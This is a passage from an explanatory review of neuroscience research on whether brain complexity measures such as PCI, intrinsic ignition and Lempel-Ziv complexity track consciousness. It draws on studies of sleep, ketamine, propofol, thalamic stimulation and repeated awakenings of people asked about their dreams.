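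The model shows that weaker coupling could produce this change without any change in the wiring, but it doesn't establish weaker coupling as the cause. The researchers varied only G to fit the two states, so any difference in coordination had to appear as a difference in G. In a real brain, noisier regions or off-periods could have a similar effect. The model's agreement with the ignition scores is also only partly an independent test, because intrinsic ignition is calculated from how closely regions stay in step, which the researchers also used to choose G.

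#### A slope instead of a step

The scores of individual regions can also help test the workspace theory. If a distinct set of regions forms the workspace, those regions should have much higher intrinsic ignition than the rest, and a graph of the scores from highest to lowest should drop sharply between the two groups. Deco and colleagues found a smooth curve in both wakefulness and N3, with no clear boundary between workspace regions and others.

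They consider this compatible with the theory, because some regions still scored higher and could play a larger part in broadcasting information. But this gives the theory little support, since almost any network has some regions that are better connected than others. The smooth curve is not strong evidence against a workspace either. If each person had a sharp boundary in a slightly different place, averaging 18 people would still produce a smooth curve.

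### Later uses of intrinsic ignition

Deco and colleagues suggested applying the measure to people under anaesthesia or on psychedelic drugs, and to vegetative, minimally conscious and locked-in patients. Locked-in patients would be especially informative, as they were for PCI.

Later studies have measured intrinsic ignition during meditation (*Characterizing the Dynamical Complexity Underlying Meditation*, 2019) and in children born very early (*Disrupted resting-sate brain network dynamics in children born extremely preterm*, 2023). Neither study compares conscious and unconscious states. If intrinsic ignition differs between meditation and ordinary rest, for example, it must depend on something other than whether a person is conscious, such as attention or what the person is experiencing.

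The meditation study also changed the calculation, linking two regions when both have an event at the same time instead of comparing their phases. The study of preterm children does compare phases, but it includes much slower fluctuations, with cycles of up to 100 seconds. Scores from the three studies are therefore not directly comparable, and a value typical of N3 in one could mean something different in another.

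## Drugs and brain stimulation that separate experience, responsiveness and complexity

Deep sleep and propofol reduce arousal, responsiveness, memory and probably experience at the same time. Researchers therefore look for cases in which these do not all change together, such as a person who has vivid experiences without responding, or an animal that wakes while still breathing an anaesthetic.

Ketamine provides the clearest case in people because it can leave someone unresponsive but dreaming. In that state, complexity should stay high if it follows experience and fall if it follows responsiveness.

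### Propofol, xenon and ketamine compared

In *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (2015), Sarasso, Boly and colleagues tested these predictions in 18 healthy volunteers. They randomly assigned six people to each drug and measured PCI twice, before giving the drug and after the person had stopped responding to any stimulus. In each group, three people received the magnetic pulses over the premotor cortex and three over the parietal cortex. A few minutes after the volunteers could respond again, the researchers asked them what they had experienced.

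| Drug | Mean PCI awake (range) | Mean PCI unresponsive (range) | People who reported an experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.50 (0.42–0.59) | 0.24 (0.20–0.30) | 0 of 6 |
| Xenon | 0.47 (0.44–0.53) | 0.17 (0.08–0.24) | 0 of 6 |
| Ketamine | 0.48 (0.41–0.58) | 0.44 (0.35–0.55) | 6 of 6 |

All six people on ketamine described long, vivid dreams with a story, strong emotions and no connection to the laboratory. One person on xenon had an impression of feeling something just before waking, but could not recall what. Complexity scores were above the benchmark study's cut-off of 0.31 for everyone on ketamine and below it for everyone on the other two drugs.

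Propofol and xenon lowered PCI in different ways. Under propofol, the response to the pulse was small and stayed near the stimulated spot. Under xenon, the pulse set off a large slow wave that spread over much of the cortex but was nearly the same everywhere. Sarasso and colleagues interpret the propofol result as a loss of integration and the xenon result as a loss of differentiation. The response covered more of the cortex under xenon than under ketamine, so a measure of spread alone would have ranked the people given ketamine, who reported dreams, below the people given xenon, who reported nothing.

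Two other proposed signs of consciousness do not distinguish ketamine from propofol. Sarasso and colleagues note that ketamine, even at doses too low for anaesthesia, suppresses the late P300 response to sounds as much as propofol does. Both drugs also weaken the connections from the front of the brain to the back. As in REM sleep, these signs seem to depend on contact with the surroundings rather than on experience itself.

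#### What 18 people can show

Six people had high PCI scores while unresponsive, which is good evidence, even from so small a sample, that PCI does not simply measure responsiveness. The experiment also shows that an anaesthetic can make someone unresponsive without greatly lowering PCI, although with six people the researchers could have missed a modest drop.

It is harder to conclude that PCI stayed high because people were dreaming. Everyone on ketamine reported a dream and no one else did, so any other difference between the drugs could explain the scores equally well. For example, ketamine raises acetylcholine levels in the cortex, as happens naturally in REM sleep. It also does not strengthen inhibition, as propofol does, or open the potassium channels that xenon opens. To separate experience from these effects, researchers need to compare people on the same drug who did and did not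 have an experience. *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures* aims to make this comparison for dreaming under propofol.

The reports are also open to doubt because propofol impairs memory, even in healthy people. Sarasso and colleagues think it unlikely that all the volunteers on propofol and xenon forgot their dreams, because they were healthy, received only one drug and answered questions within minutes. The sample is also too small to rule out occasional dreaming. If one person in five dreamed under propofol and remembered it, a group of six would still include no one who recalled a dream about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

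The six volunteers given ketamine probably had the dreams they reported, rather than inventing them as they woke. Four of them hallucinated while waking, but these four could distinguish that final phase, when the room looked distorted, from a long earlier period when they were cut off from their surroundings. The volunteers also confirmed their accounts an hour later. However, no one can show that the dreams were under way during the few minutes of magnetic pulses.

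### Ketamine from low doses to anaesthesia

Alnagger, Cardone and colleagues report in *Neurophysiological Markers of (Dis)Connectedness* that ketamine doses below about 0.15 milligrams per kilogram reduce pain sensitivity without obvious mental effects. At 0.3 to 0.5 mg/kg, people become less alert, remember less and think less clearly. As the dose increases, their perception may become distorted and they may feel detached from themselves or their surroundings. They usually stop responding at an intravenous dose of 1 to 2 mg/kg, and giving more does not seem to deepen the sedation. Responsiveness therefore has a fairly clear dose threshold, but people often continue to have experiences above it.

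This can cause misleading readings on the monitors that anaesthetists use. The bispectral index, calculated from the EEG, runs from 0 for no brain activity to 100 for wakefulness. When patients already on propofol or sevoflurane receive 0.5 mg/kg of ketamine, the index rises even though they are receiving more anaesthetic. Alnagger and colleagues suggest that the patients may be having disconnected experiences. A simpler explanation is that ketamine strengthens fast rhythms in the EEG, which raise the index whether or not the patient is experiencing anything.

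#### Sleep and ketamine in the same cats

Pascovich, Castro‐Zaballa and colleagues (2022) compared three doses of ketamine with natural sleep in *Ketamine and sleep modulate neural complexity dynamics in cats*, recording from electrodes inside the skulls of five cats. They calculated the Lempel-Ziv complexity of each brain area separately during wakefulness and sleep, and after injecting 5, 10 or 15 mg/kg of ketamine into a muscle. All three doses were too low for anaesthesia.

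Sleep had much the same effect across the cortex. Complexity was lowest in deep NREM sleep and about equal in REM sleep and wakefulness. For ketamine, the researchers expected complexity to rise at low doses and fall again as the dose approached an anaesthetic level. They found this pattern in the prefrontal and auditory areas of the right hemisphere, but in only two of the five cats. In the somatosensory and parietal areas, complexity tended to fall first and then rise. In the visual cortex, complexity changed in opposite directions in the two cats tested.

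Each cat had electrodes in only some of these areas, so several results depend on one or two animals. A single score for the whole brain summarises the change in sleep reasonably well, because complexity moves in the same direction in nearly every area, but it can hide the effects of a drug that raises complexity in one area and lowers it in another.

Ketamine left PCI close to waking values in people, but in the macaque scans it changed coordination patterns much as propofol did. The monkeys' deep anaesthesia may explain the discrepancy, or fMRI patterns and PCI may respond to different effects of the drug.

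### Signal diversity under psychedelics

Low-dose ketamine and the psychedelics LSD and psilocybin greatly change what people experience but leave them awake. Pascovich and colleagues cite recordings of the brain's magnetic fields in which the spontaneous signal was more diverse on each of the three drugs than on a placebo. Later EEG studies found the same for low-dose ketamine.

These results make it hard to treat signal diversity as a scale of consciousness, because a person on LSD would rank as more conscious than an alert person who has taken nothing. If being conscious means having any experience at all, both are equally conscious, and increases in diversity above the waking level must reflect something else.

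Pascovich and colleagues favour the idea that the increase in signal diversity under psychedelics reflects the range of a person's experience. Psychedelics can make imagery more vivid and thought more flexible, and a faster succession of different experiences should involve more varied brain activity. REM sleep is hard to reconcile with this idea, because dreams can be just as strange and vivid, yet signal diversity in REM sleep is no higher than in ordinary wakefulness. One possible explanation is that dreamers lack the stream of sights and sounds that a person on LSD still receives.

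Alternatively, the drugs may make brain signals noisier. A drug that made the timing of neurons less reliable would raise the Lempel-Ziv score even if experience stayed the same or became more confused. The cat study offers some evidence on both sides. In undrugged cats, playing sounds raised complexity from 0.66 to 0.70 in the prefrontal cortex and from 0.63 to 0.66 in the auditory cortex, so having more to process can increase complexity. The researchers predicted that ketamine would amplify this effect, as it should if the drug enriches the experience of a sound, but it did not. However, they tested only three cats.

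Alnagger and colleagues report that the cortex's response to a magnetic pulse looks much the same on low-dose ketamine as in ordinary wakefulness. This suggests that the extra diversity reflects the brain's ongoing activity rather than its capacity for complex responses. *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* used a multi-scale measure that does not simply increase with randomness, and found that complexity fell dramatically under propofol but stayed higher under ketamine. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between those two drugs. It is still unclear whether noise explains the results for LSD and psilocybin. Researchers could help answer this by asking people on a steady dose to rate their experience repeatedly, then checking whether diversity rises and falls with the ratings.

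### Waking rats during anaesthesia

Scott and Carhart-Harris said that raising the brain's complexity without raising awareness would count against a link between the two. Pal, Li and colleagues may have done this in rats (*Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity*, 2020).

The rats breathed sevoflurane at a concentration suitable for surgery. After 75 minutes, the researchers used a fine probe to deliver a second drug to a small area of either the prefrontal or the parietal cortex for 12.5 minutes, while the sevoflurane continued. Some rats received carbachol, which imitates acetylcholine, and others received noradrenaline.

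Only carbachol in the prefrontal cortex woke the animals. All the rats in that group turned upright or tried to, and some moved about freely. The table gives the complexity of the frontal cortex signal relative to surrogate signals with the same power spectrum. It also gives coherence, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely the fast rhythms (125–155 cycles a second) at different sites match. Each cell lists the values in wakefulness, on sevoflurane alone, and with the second drug added.

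| Second drug and site | Did the rats wake? | Frontal complexity | Coherence of fast rhythms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbachol, prefrontal | Yes | 1.0 → 0.70 → 1.0 | 0.49 → 0.37 → 0.38 |
| Carbachol, parietal | No | 1.0 → 0.78 → 0.97 | 0.60 → 0.32 → 0.32 |
| Noradrenaline, prefrontal | No | 1.1 → 0.80 → 0.95 | 0.59 → 0.29 → 0.31 |
| Noradrenaline, parietal | No | 1.0 → 0.79 → 0.93 | 0.65 → 0.33 → 0.35 |

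Complexity largely recovered in all four groups, although only one group woke. Coherence stayed low in all four, even in rats that were up and moving, and rose again only after the sevoflurane stopped. Coherence therefore seems to depend on whether the anaesthetic is in the brain. Complexity changed with the general state of the EEG. Slow waves in the EEG shrank after every treatment.

Pal and colleagues suggest that complexity may follow acetylcholine levels more closely than it follows waking behaviour. Carbachol in the prefrontal cortex raised acetylcholine there about fivefold, and the other treatments raised it less. Acetylcholine is also high in REM sleep and under ketamine, so it could help to explain the high PCI of the volunteers on ketamine without reference to their dreams.

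The separation between complexity and waking is not quite complete. Only in the rats that woke did frontal complexity not differ significantly from its original level, although it was only slightly lower in the parietal carbachol group. Pal and colleagues also calculated complexity across 25 to 29 electrodes in four more rats. It rose from 0.76 to 0.90, close to the waking value of 0.92, but all four rats had received carbachol in the prefrontal cortex. The evidence for high complexity without waking therefore comes only from single-channel scores, and none of it concerns PCI.

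#### A motionless rat

A rat that lies still with a complex EEG may be unconscious, in which case complexity is not sufficient for consciousness. But it may also be dreaming, like the volunteers on ketamine. Complexity would then still match experience, and the rat's stillness would be a misleading sign of unconsciousness.

The experiment does not show which of these possibilities is correct. Pal and colleagues use "level of consciousness" to mean wakefulness as judged by behaviour, and they say their results do not support conclusions about what the animals experienced. Because the rats were in a sealed chamber, the researchers could only watch for spontaneous movement and could not test whether a motionless rat would react to a touch. They separated complexity only from waking behaviour, a narrower result than the title of their paper suggests.

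The rats that woke are more informative because they got up and walked about, so they were probably conscious, unless they were doing something like sleepwalking. If they were conscious, consciousness does not require normal coherence of fast rhythms between distant areas of the cortex, which is a serious problem for monitors based on this kind of connectivity. Maschke, Duclos and Blain-Moraes (2022), in *Paradoxical markers of conscious levels*, likewise note a growing number of counterexamples to proposed markers of unconsciousness under anaesthesia. These markers include weaker connections between frontal and parietal areas, disrupted network hubs and reduced complexity.

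### Stimulating the thalamus

Electrical stimulation of the central thalamus can also wake an animal during anaesthesia. This region receives signals from the brainstem's arousal system and connects with large parts of the cortex.

Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues (2022), in *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness*, implanted electrodes in two macaques and kept them on a constant dose of propofol. On an arousal scale from 0 to 11, both animals scored 11 when awake and 0 under propofol. Weak stimulation of the central thalamus raised the score to 3, and strong stimulation raised it to 9. The monkeys opened their eyes, moved their limbs and breathed spontaneously. Stimulating a control site in the ventrolateral thalamus, a few millimetres away, left the score at 0, so the effect depended on which part of the thalamus was stimulated.

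Strong central stimulation also reduced delta waves, made the EEG spectrum more varied and increased activity in the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex. The range of coordination patterns seen with fMRI widened again, and the brain's widespread response to unexpected sound sequences, which propofol had disrupted, returned. Tasserie and colleagues conclude that stimulation restored both arousal and awareness.

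The evidence for arousal is stronger than the evidence for awareness. *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* points out that the researchers did not run the sound test while stimulating the control site. We therefore cannot attribute the return of the response specifically to the central thalamus. The recovery was also incomplete, since connections between the thalamus and the cortex stayed weaker than in wakefulness.

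Two other groups have found similar effects. Bastos and colleagues stimulated the thalamus of two macaques in 28.5-second bursts during a light infusion of propofol. The animals showed signs of waking, and the stimulation partly reversed the drug's effects on cortical activity. *Brain state identification and neuromodulation to promote recovery of consciousness* describes an experiment in which Redinbaugh and colleagues roused macaques from stable anaesthesia by stimulating the central lateral nucleus of the thalamus with pulses at 50 cycles a second.

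#### What stimulation shows about cause

These experiments show that activity in the central thalamus can cause waking, because the researchers controlled when the current was on and the drug stayed the same. They also show that the brain can leave a state of low complexity while propofol is still present.

The thalamic stimulation experiments do not show that greater complexity woke the animals, because the current could have raised complexity and arousal separately. In Tasserie and colleagues' monkeys, it also raised heart rate and blood pressure, which are not plausible causes of consciousness. Thalamic stimulation reverses anaesthesia but restores arousal, movement, varied brain activity and probably experience together, so it does not separate them, whereas the rat experiment did separate complexity from waking.

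The effect also depends on the frequency of stimulation. According to *Thalamus and consciousness*, a review, stimulating the central lateral nucleus of an awake primate at some frequencies disturbed its consciousness, with features resembling an absence seizure. In another experiment, fast stimulation of the nucleus made animals more aroused, while slow stimulation made them stop what they were doing.

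A test of whether complexity itself matters would have to change complexity while holding arousal steady, and then establish whether experience changed. Animals cannot report such a change. For example, a monkey woken by electrical brain stimulation cannot say whether it was dreaming before the stimulation began.

### Gradual or stepwise loss

If consciousness depends on complexity, it might fade as complexity falls or end suddenly when complexity drops below some threshold. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor decomposition reveals discrete cortical reorganization under graded propofol anesthesia*, looked for gradual and sudden changes in 17 patients about to have surgery. They recorded 64-channel EEG while the patients were awake and at target propofol concentrations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 micrograms per millilitre. They waited for each concentration to settle, recorded for five to seven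 minutes, and then tested whether the patient responded.

They measured complexity with approximate entropy, which shows how often similar short stretches of signal diverge at the next sample. It is low when a signal is regular. The average fell at every step, from 0.72 in wakefulness to 0.33 at the highest dose.

They also estimated how many independent patterns the channels contained. If λ is the strength of each pattern, the effective number is:

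D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Three equally strong patterns give an effective number of 3. If their strengths are 8, 1 and 1, it is 100/66, or about 1.5, because one pattern dominates. The effective number did not change significantly at the lowest dose but was clearly lower at 2 micrograms and above.

Both declines look fairly gradual, but the group average would slope down smoothly even if each patient's score dropped abruptly at a different dose.

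#### The evidence for a jump

Tong and colleagues used bicoherence to look for jumps in individual patients. Bicoherence measures whether two rhythms in a signal keep a fixed relationship with a third rhythm at the sum of their frequencies, such as rhythms of 5, 6 and 11 cycles a second. They reduced the results to two main components, slow coupling at the front of the head and alpha coupling at the back. For each patient, they compared a model in which a component changed in steps with one in which it followed a smooth curve.

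The stepwise model fitted the slow frontal component better in 14 of the 17 patients, but fitted alpha coupling at the back of the head better in only 5. Tong and colleagues conclude that a sudden reorganisation, at a concentration of about 2 micrograms per millilitre, underlies the gradual changes in the EEG.

The design gives the stepwise model an advantage. The researchers raised the dose in steps and fixed the model's jumps at the dose changes, so a signal that only followed the concentration would also appear to move in steps. Even with this advantage, the stepwise model explained only 27% of the variation in the frontal component, compared with 23% for the smooth curve. A slow, continuous increase in the dose would be a fairer test, because any sudden change would then have to come from the brain.

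The proposed threshold also comes too early to mark the loss of responsiveness. Patients generally still responded at 2 micrograms, and became deeply unresponsive at 3 and 4. The jump could mark a change in experience before patients stopped responding, but the researchers did not ask them what they were experiencing.

#### Different changes at different times

Recordings from inside the brain suggest that gradual and sudden changes occur together. In the macaques that Bastos and colleagues studied, beta rhythms strengthened three to seven minutes before the eyes closed. By the time they closed, cortical neurons were firing at about half their waking rate, and the rate kept falling for about another 15 minutes. When the eyes reopened, the firing rate in most areas had returned to roughly what it was when they closed, but fast gamma activity was still reduced in several areas ten minutes later.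 A steady change in firing may therefore produce a sudden change in behaviour when the firing rate crosses a threshold.

Science News' *Anesthesia steals consciousness in stages* describes another monkey study in which the transition under propofol happened in stages, rather than gradually or abruptly, as networks that had been synchronised began to act separately. Recovery may also happen in stages. Pal and colleagues cite an experiment in which the brain activity of rats waking from the anaesthetic isoflurane passed through several distinct states.

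Responsiveness, memory and experience may end at different doses or in different ways. Someone might abruptly stop answering while their experience fades over several minutes, or keep dreaming just as vividly until the dream suddenly stops. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to hold the drug at several steady levels, rouse people from each, and ask whether they had been experiencing something vivid, something faint or nothing.

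## Waking people and asking what they experienced

Several groups have held the sleep stage or drug dose steady, woken people repeatedly and asked what they had been experiencing. This is the best available test of whether complexity follows experience, because comparing wakefulness with N3, or ketamine with propofol, changes arousal and brain chemistry as well as experience. The same person, woken twice from the same stage of NREM sleep, may describe a dream the first time and have nothing to report the second. A complexity measure that tracks experience should be higher just before a report of experience than just before a report of none, while one that tracks only arousal or responsiveness should be about the same before both.

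The researchers record the brain continuously, wake the person, ask at once what was going through his or her mind, and then let the person fall asleep again. Laboratories sort the answers differently, so Wong and colleagues defined three standard categories for their 2025 dream database:

- **Experience:** the person recalls at least some content, such as an image or a thought.
- **Experience without recall:** the person is sure of having experienced something but cannot say what. Researchers also call this a white dream.
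- **No experience:** the person recalls nothing and has no impression that there was anything to recall.

A study that asks only whether people remember a dream would group white dreams with no experience, although people who report white dreams are confident that they were conscious.

The database combines 20 sets of recordings, covering 2,643 awakenings of 505 people. The table covers the 1,550 awakenings that the database's creators used to compare sleep stages.

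| Stage | Awakenings | Experience | Experience without recall | No experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 110 | 88% | 1% | 11% |
| N2 | 861 | 56% | 8% | 36% |
| N3 | 64 | 48% | 11% | 41% |
| REM | 515 | 81% | 2% | 17% |

By these figures, 59% of awakenings from N3 followed an experience of some kind, though the estimate comes from only 64 awakenings.

Arousal varies somewhat within a sleep stage. Wong and colleagues applied an automatic sleep-scoring program to the 30 seconds before each report in six of the datasets. The program scored NREM sleep as more like wakefulness before reports of experience than before reports of none. Sleepers who reported experiences may therefore have been slightly closer to waking, so a small difference in complexity between the two kinds of awakening could still come from arousal.

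### Slow waves at the back of the brain

Siclari, Baird and colleagues (2017), in *The neural correlates of dreaming*, recorded sleepers with 256 electrodes and estimated the activity of each part of the cortex in the last 20 seconds before waking them. One experiment included 233 awakenings of 32 people, and another included 815 awakenings of seven people trained to report their dreams.

In N2 sleep, slow activity of 1 to 4 cycles a second was weaker before people reported an experience than before they reported none. The difference appeared in the parietal and occipital cortex, an area the researchers call the posterior hot zone. They found a similar difference in REM sleep, but that comparison included only ten people.

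Regional differences in off-periods could explain how people dream in a stage known for its slow waves. If off-periods prevent neurons from affecting one another, a region with fewer of them could stay integrated while much of the cortex could not. A complexity score averaged over the whole head might miss that difference.

White dreams helped the researchers separate experience from memory. Slow activity in the posterior hot zone was weaker before white dreams than before reports of no experience, but did not differ significantly between white dreams and dreams with content. Fast activity in frontal and parietal areas was stronger when people could recall what they had dreamed. Weak slow activity at the back of the brain therefore seems to go with having an experience, and fast activity elsewhere with remembering it.

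In a third experiment, a program monitored the posterior hot zone of seven new volunteers during NREM sleep and triggered an awakening when slow and fast activity crossed set thresholds. After the researchers discarded recordings with artefacts, 62 awakenings remained. The program was right in 33 of the 36 cases where it predicted an experience and 21 of the 26 where it predicted none. Its overall accuracy was 87%, whereas always guessing "experience" would have been right 61% of the time. This is strong evidence for a link between the activity and experience, because each prediction came before the report. But the program triggered awakenings only when the activity was clearly of one kind or the other, so we should not expect the same accuracy at random moments.

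#### Experience or recall

Ruby (2020), in *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, objects that these experiments reveal the correlates of dream recall at best. A person with nothing to report may have forgotten a dream, so an unknown number of the recordings labelled "no experience" may have been made during dreams. Ruby also points out that the posterior hot zone includes the temporo-parietal junction, an area involved in memory. This area is more active in people who often recall their dreams, and damage to it can stop people from reporting dreams.

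The results for white dreams count against part of this objection, because the posterior hot zone shows the same change when people cannot recall any content. However, someone who reports a white dream still remembers having an experience. The region could support that minimal memory, and researchers would record a completely forgotten dream as no experience.

Ruby lists 14 earlier studies that used the same general method as Siclari and colleagues, who did not cite them, and describes the studies' results as inconsistent. Later studies of older adults and people with narcolepsy partly reproduced the 2017 findings.

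*The Dream Catcher experiment* (Wong, Noreika and colleagues, 2020) did not reproduce them. One team prepared 54 one-minute recordings of N2 and N3 sleep from nine people, half from before a dream report and half from before a report of no experience. A second team, which did not know the reports, tried to sort the recordings using the strength of the EEG at different frequencies and electrodes. It made five attempts, each with a little more information, and never did significantly better than chance. The blinding is a strength because the analysts could not adjust their methods to fit the answers. But they used a program that groups similar recordings, and with so few recordings it could easily have missed a modest difference in one region.

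The pooled database also suggests a weak link. Its creators trained programs to tell experience from no experience using three electrodes. They then measured how often a program scored a random recording with experience higher than a random one without, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. The best program did this 59% of the time in NREM sleep and 70% in REM sleep. The NREM figure may overstate the link, because the analysis combined N1, N2 and N3, and a program could beat chance just by recognising N1, from which nearly everyone reports an experience. But three electrodes are a poor way to test a claim about a particular region.

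The link between experience and weaker slow activity at the back of the brain is therefore plausible, but too unreliable to show whether a particular sleeper is dreaming. Stucky cites a recent review that found no consensus on the neural correlates of dreaming.

### Pulses in the last half-minute

In *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness* (2016), Nieminen, Gosseries and colleagues made the same comparison using magnetic pulses. Six people slept in the laboratory for a total of 29 nights and gave 187 usable reports after NREM sleep. They described an experience in 70 of these reports, a white dream in 39 and no experience in 78. The researchers counted white dreams as experience and analysed the pulses from the last 30 seconds before each awakening.

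When people went on to report no experience, the pulse caused a larger negative wave at about 200 milliseconds, like the slow wave that a pulse typically sets off in deep sleep. The timing of the response in the alpha band also stayed consistent from one pulse to the next for less time, 159 milliseconds compared with 190 before reports of experience and 226 in wakefulness. The responses of dreaming sleepers were therefore closer to those of waking people. A larger negative wave also went with a shorter dream description, but the correlation was 0.21, so wave size explained only about 4% of the variation in length.

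Responses to pulses given two to two and a half minutes before the awakening showed none of these differences. A PCI measurement averages responses over several minutes, so if experience in NREM sleep comes and goes this quickly, the measurement will often mix periods with and without experience.

The researchers could not calculate PCI because they had only about 11 usable pulses per awakening, and PCI needs more than a hundred. So we do not know whether the responses before reports of experience were more complex by that measure.

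The evidence from the negative wave is stronger than that from the rhythm. Nieminen and colleagues tested four frequency bands, and only alpha gave a significant result (p = 0.028), which would not be significant after a standard correction for four tests. One participant's responses differed from the others', so they increased the strength of that participant's pulses and used only the nights recorded at the new strength. They suspected that the original pulses had been too weak to set off a slow wave. This is a reasonable explanation, but they made the change after seeing the responses. Lee and colleagues (2019), several of whom had worked on this experiment, also found differences in connectivity at the back of the cortex between NREM awakenings with and without dreams.

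### Lempel-Ziv complexity and dreams in N2

The Lempel-Ziv complexity of the spontaneous EEG is easier to test by waking people, because it needs only a few seconds of recording. In *EEG Signal Diversity Varies With Sleep Stage and Aspects of Dream Experience* (2021), Aamodt, Nilsen and colleagues kept people awake all night and woke them repeatedly as they slept the next morning. Complexity fell as NREM sleep deepened, but within N2 it did not differ significantly between awakenings with and without dreams. Over the back of the head, it was higher when people described their dreams as more like perceiving than thinking.

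Aamodt and colleagues repeated the test in their 2023 study of evening sleep, in which complexity also fell from N1 to N3. They compared 99 awakenings from N2 by the complexity of the signal at the back of the head in the last 30 seconds before each one.

| Report from N2 | Awakenings | Estimated mean complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 73 | 0.467 |
| Experience without recall | 16 | 0.468 |
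| No experience | 10 | 0.461 |

The differences were not significant overall (p = 0.79), and no electrode showed a significant difference. Complexity was also unrelated to how diverse, vivid or perceptual people said their dreams were, so the one positive result from 2021 was not replicated.

Only ten reports described no experience, but the scores varied so little that the result is still informative. Based on the published uncertainties, the true difference in scores between experience and no experience is probably between about −0.01 and 0.02. In the same study, average complexity over the whole head fell by 0.045 from wakefulness to N2. Experience may still have a small effect, but most of this drop probably occurs whether or not the sleeper is dreaming.

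### Twenty volunteers on propofol

Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025), in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, applied both kinds of complexity measure to people on a steady dose of an anaesthetic. They gave 20 healthy volunteers just enough propofol to produce deep sedation, in which a person does not react to a voice but can still be roused by something stronger. The researchers then followed the same procedure up to three times with each person:

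1. Give up to 300 magnetic pulses, about one every two seconds, and record the responses.
2. Record one minute of EEG without pulses.
3. Wake the volunteer by calling their name loudly and squeezing a shoulder muscle, with the propofol still running.
4. Ask "What did you experience?" and then "Did you experience anything?"

Of the 52 awakenings, 29 produced a usable answer. In the other 23, the person did not wake, did not answer or was incomprehensible. People reported an experience in 24 of the 29 and no experience in 5. Twelve of their descriptions were vivid. One volunteer described having been "part of that wolf pack".

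The researchers calculated the single-channel Lempel-Ziv complexity of the one-minute recording and the state-transition version of PCI, which counts how often the response moves between levels.

| Condition | State-transition PCI | Lempel-Ziv complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, eyes closed | 53.6 | 0.309 |
| Sedated, all recordings | 22.1 | 0.274 |
| Sedated, experience | 21.7 | 0.278 |
| Sedated, no experience | 27.3 | 0.270 |
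| Sedated, no usable report | 21.7 | 0.272 |

Both measures fell sharply from wakefulness to sedation, but neither differed significantly between the kinds of report. The average PCI was slightly higher before reports of no experience, whereas we would expect it to be lower if it tracked experience.

#### What five negative reports can decide

A comparison of 24 awakenings with 5 can detect only a very large difference. If we treat the awakenings as independent, the study would have an 80% chance of finding a true difference of about 1.4 standard deviations of the scores. With 24 awakenings in each group, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations would be enough. The PCI comparison had even less data, because only 35 of the sedation recordings contained a usable response.

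Misclassifying one person matters more in such a small group. If one of the five people who reported no experience had forgotten a dream, the expected difference between the groups would shrink by a fifth. The study therefore cannot show that complexity is unrelated to experience under propofol.

The 24 positive reports are more informative because they do not depend on the comparison with the other five. Before these reports, PCI averaged 21.7, less than half the waking value. If the reported experiences really occurred while the researchers were giving the pulses, then people can have experiences when their PCI is far below its waking level.

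### Dreaming under anaesthesia

Reports of dreams under anaesthetics are not unusual. *Dreaming during anaesthesia* (Sikka, Hu and Heifets, 2026) reviewed 157 studies with 87,866 participants. In large clinical trials, 3% to 8% of patients typically recalled a dream, compared with 40% to 80% in many laboratory experiments. Within the laboratory experiments, rates for propofol ranged from 0% to 77%.

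Sikka and colleagues think memory explains most of the gap in dream reports between hospitals and laboratories. Surgical patients often receive several drugs, wake in a busy room and may not answer questions until hours later, while laboratory volunteers usually receive one drug and answer at once. In two studies that directly compared interview times, patients recalled more dreams when researchers interviewed them immediately. But the drugs, doses and depth of sedation differ too, so some surgical patients may dream less as well as forget more.

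Two other findings affect how far we can trust the reports. In six of the eight adult studies that checked, people who often remember their dreams at home were more likely to report one after anaesthesia. Two studies of children found no such link. The adult results suggest that many people who report no experience had one but forgot it. Patients were also more likely to report a dream if someone had suggested before the operation that they imagine a favourite place. The suggestion may have caused more dreams, helped people remember them or encouraged them to produce a story.

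Only seven of the 157 studies looked for brain activity that accompanies dreaming under anaesthesia, and three of these analysed the volunteers who dreamed on ketamine but not on propofol or xenon. The most relevant of the others is by Casey and colleagues (2024), who repeatedly woke volunteers from sedation and tested ten published markers on the last 20 seconds of EEG before each awakening. Sikka and colleagues report that under propofol, but not dexmedetomidine, Lempel-Ziv complexity was lower before reports of no experience than before reports of dreams. The spectral slope distinguished the two kinds of report under both drugs.

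This conflicts less with the result of Bajwa and colleagues than it seems to, because they also found slightly higher Lempel-Ziv complexity before reports of experience and had too few reports of no experience to detect a modest effect. But Casey and colleagues made many comparisons, so their finding that a marker works with one drug and fails with another needs replication. The slope also did better than complexity in their data, so the evidence does not favour diversity over this simpler summary of the EEG.

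### Why people might dream at low complexity

The simplest explanation is that complexity measures track arousal, which would account for the large differences between wakefulness and sleep or sedation and the small or absent differences within each state. But PCI stayed high in people who were unresponsive on ketamine, and it was high in the one person tested in REM sleep. "Arousal" would therefore have to mean cortical activation that can occur without wakefulness or responsiveness. This is plausible, since acetylcholine levels are high both on ketamine and in REM sleep, but it makes the explanation harder to distinguish from the claim that PCI measures the capacity for experience.

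If PCI measures that capacity, it need not change whenever a dream begins or ends, and someone could have a high PCI while experiencing nothing. An experience during low PCI is harder to explain, because nobody can have an experience without the capacity for one. The dreams of the volunteers on propofol are therefore a problem for this view too, unless their scores of about 22 still indicate enough capacity for a simple dream. Defenders of the view could accept that they do, but would then have to lower the score below which they consider a person unconscious.

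Perhaps the experiences were degraded. Sikka and colleagues report that dreams on propofol tend to be simple and static, while dreams on ketamine are more complex and changeable. PCI is also higher on ketamine than on propofol. Aamodt and colleagues found that dreams became less diverse, vivid and perceptual as NREM sleep deepened, but within N2 these ratings did not correlate with Lempel-Ziv complexity. The main evidence for this explanation within a single sleep stage is the weak correlation between pulse responses and the length of dream reports, and a short report may reflect poor memory as much as a degraded dream.

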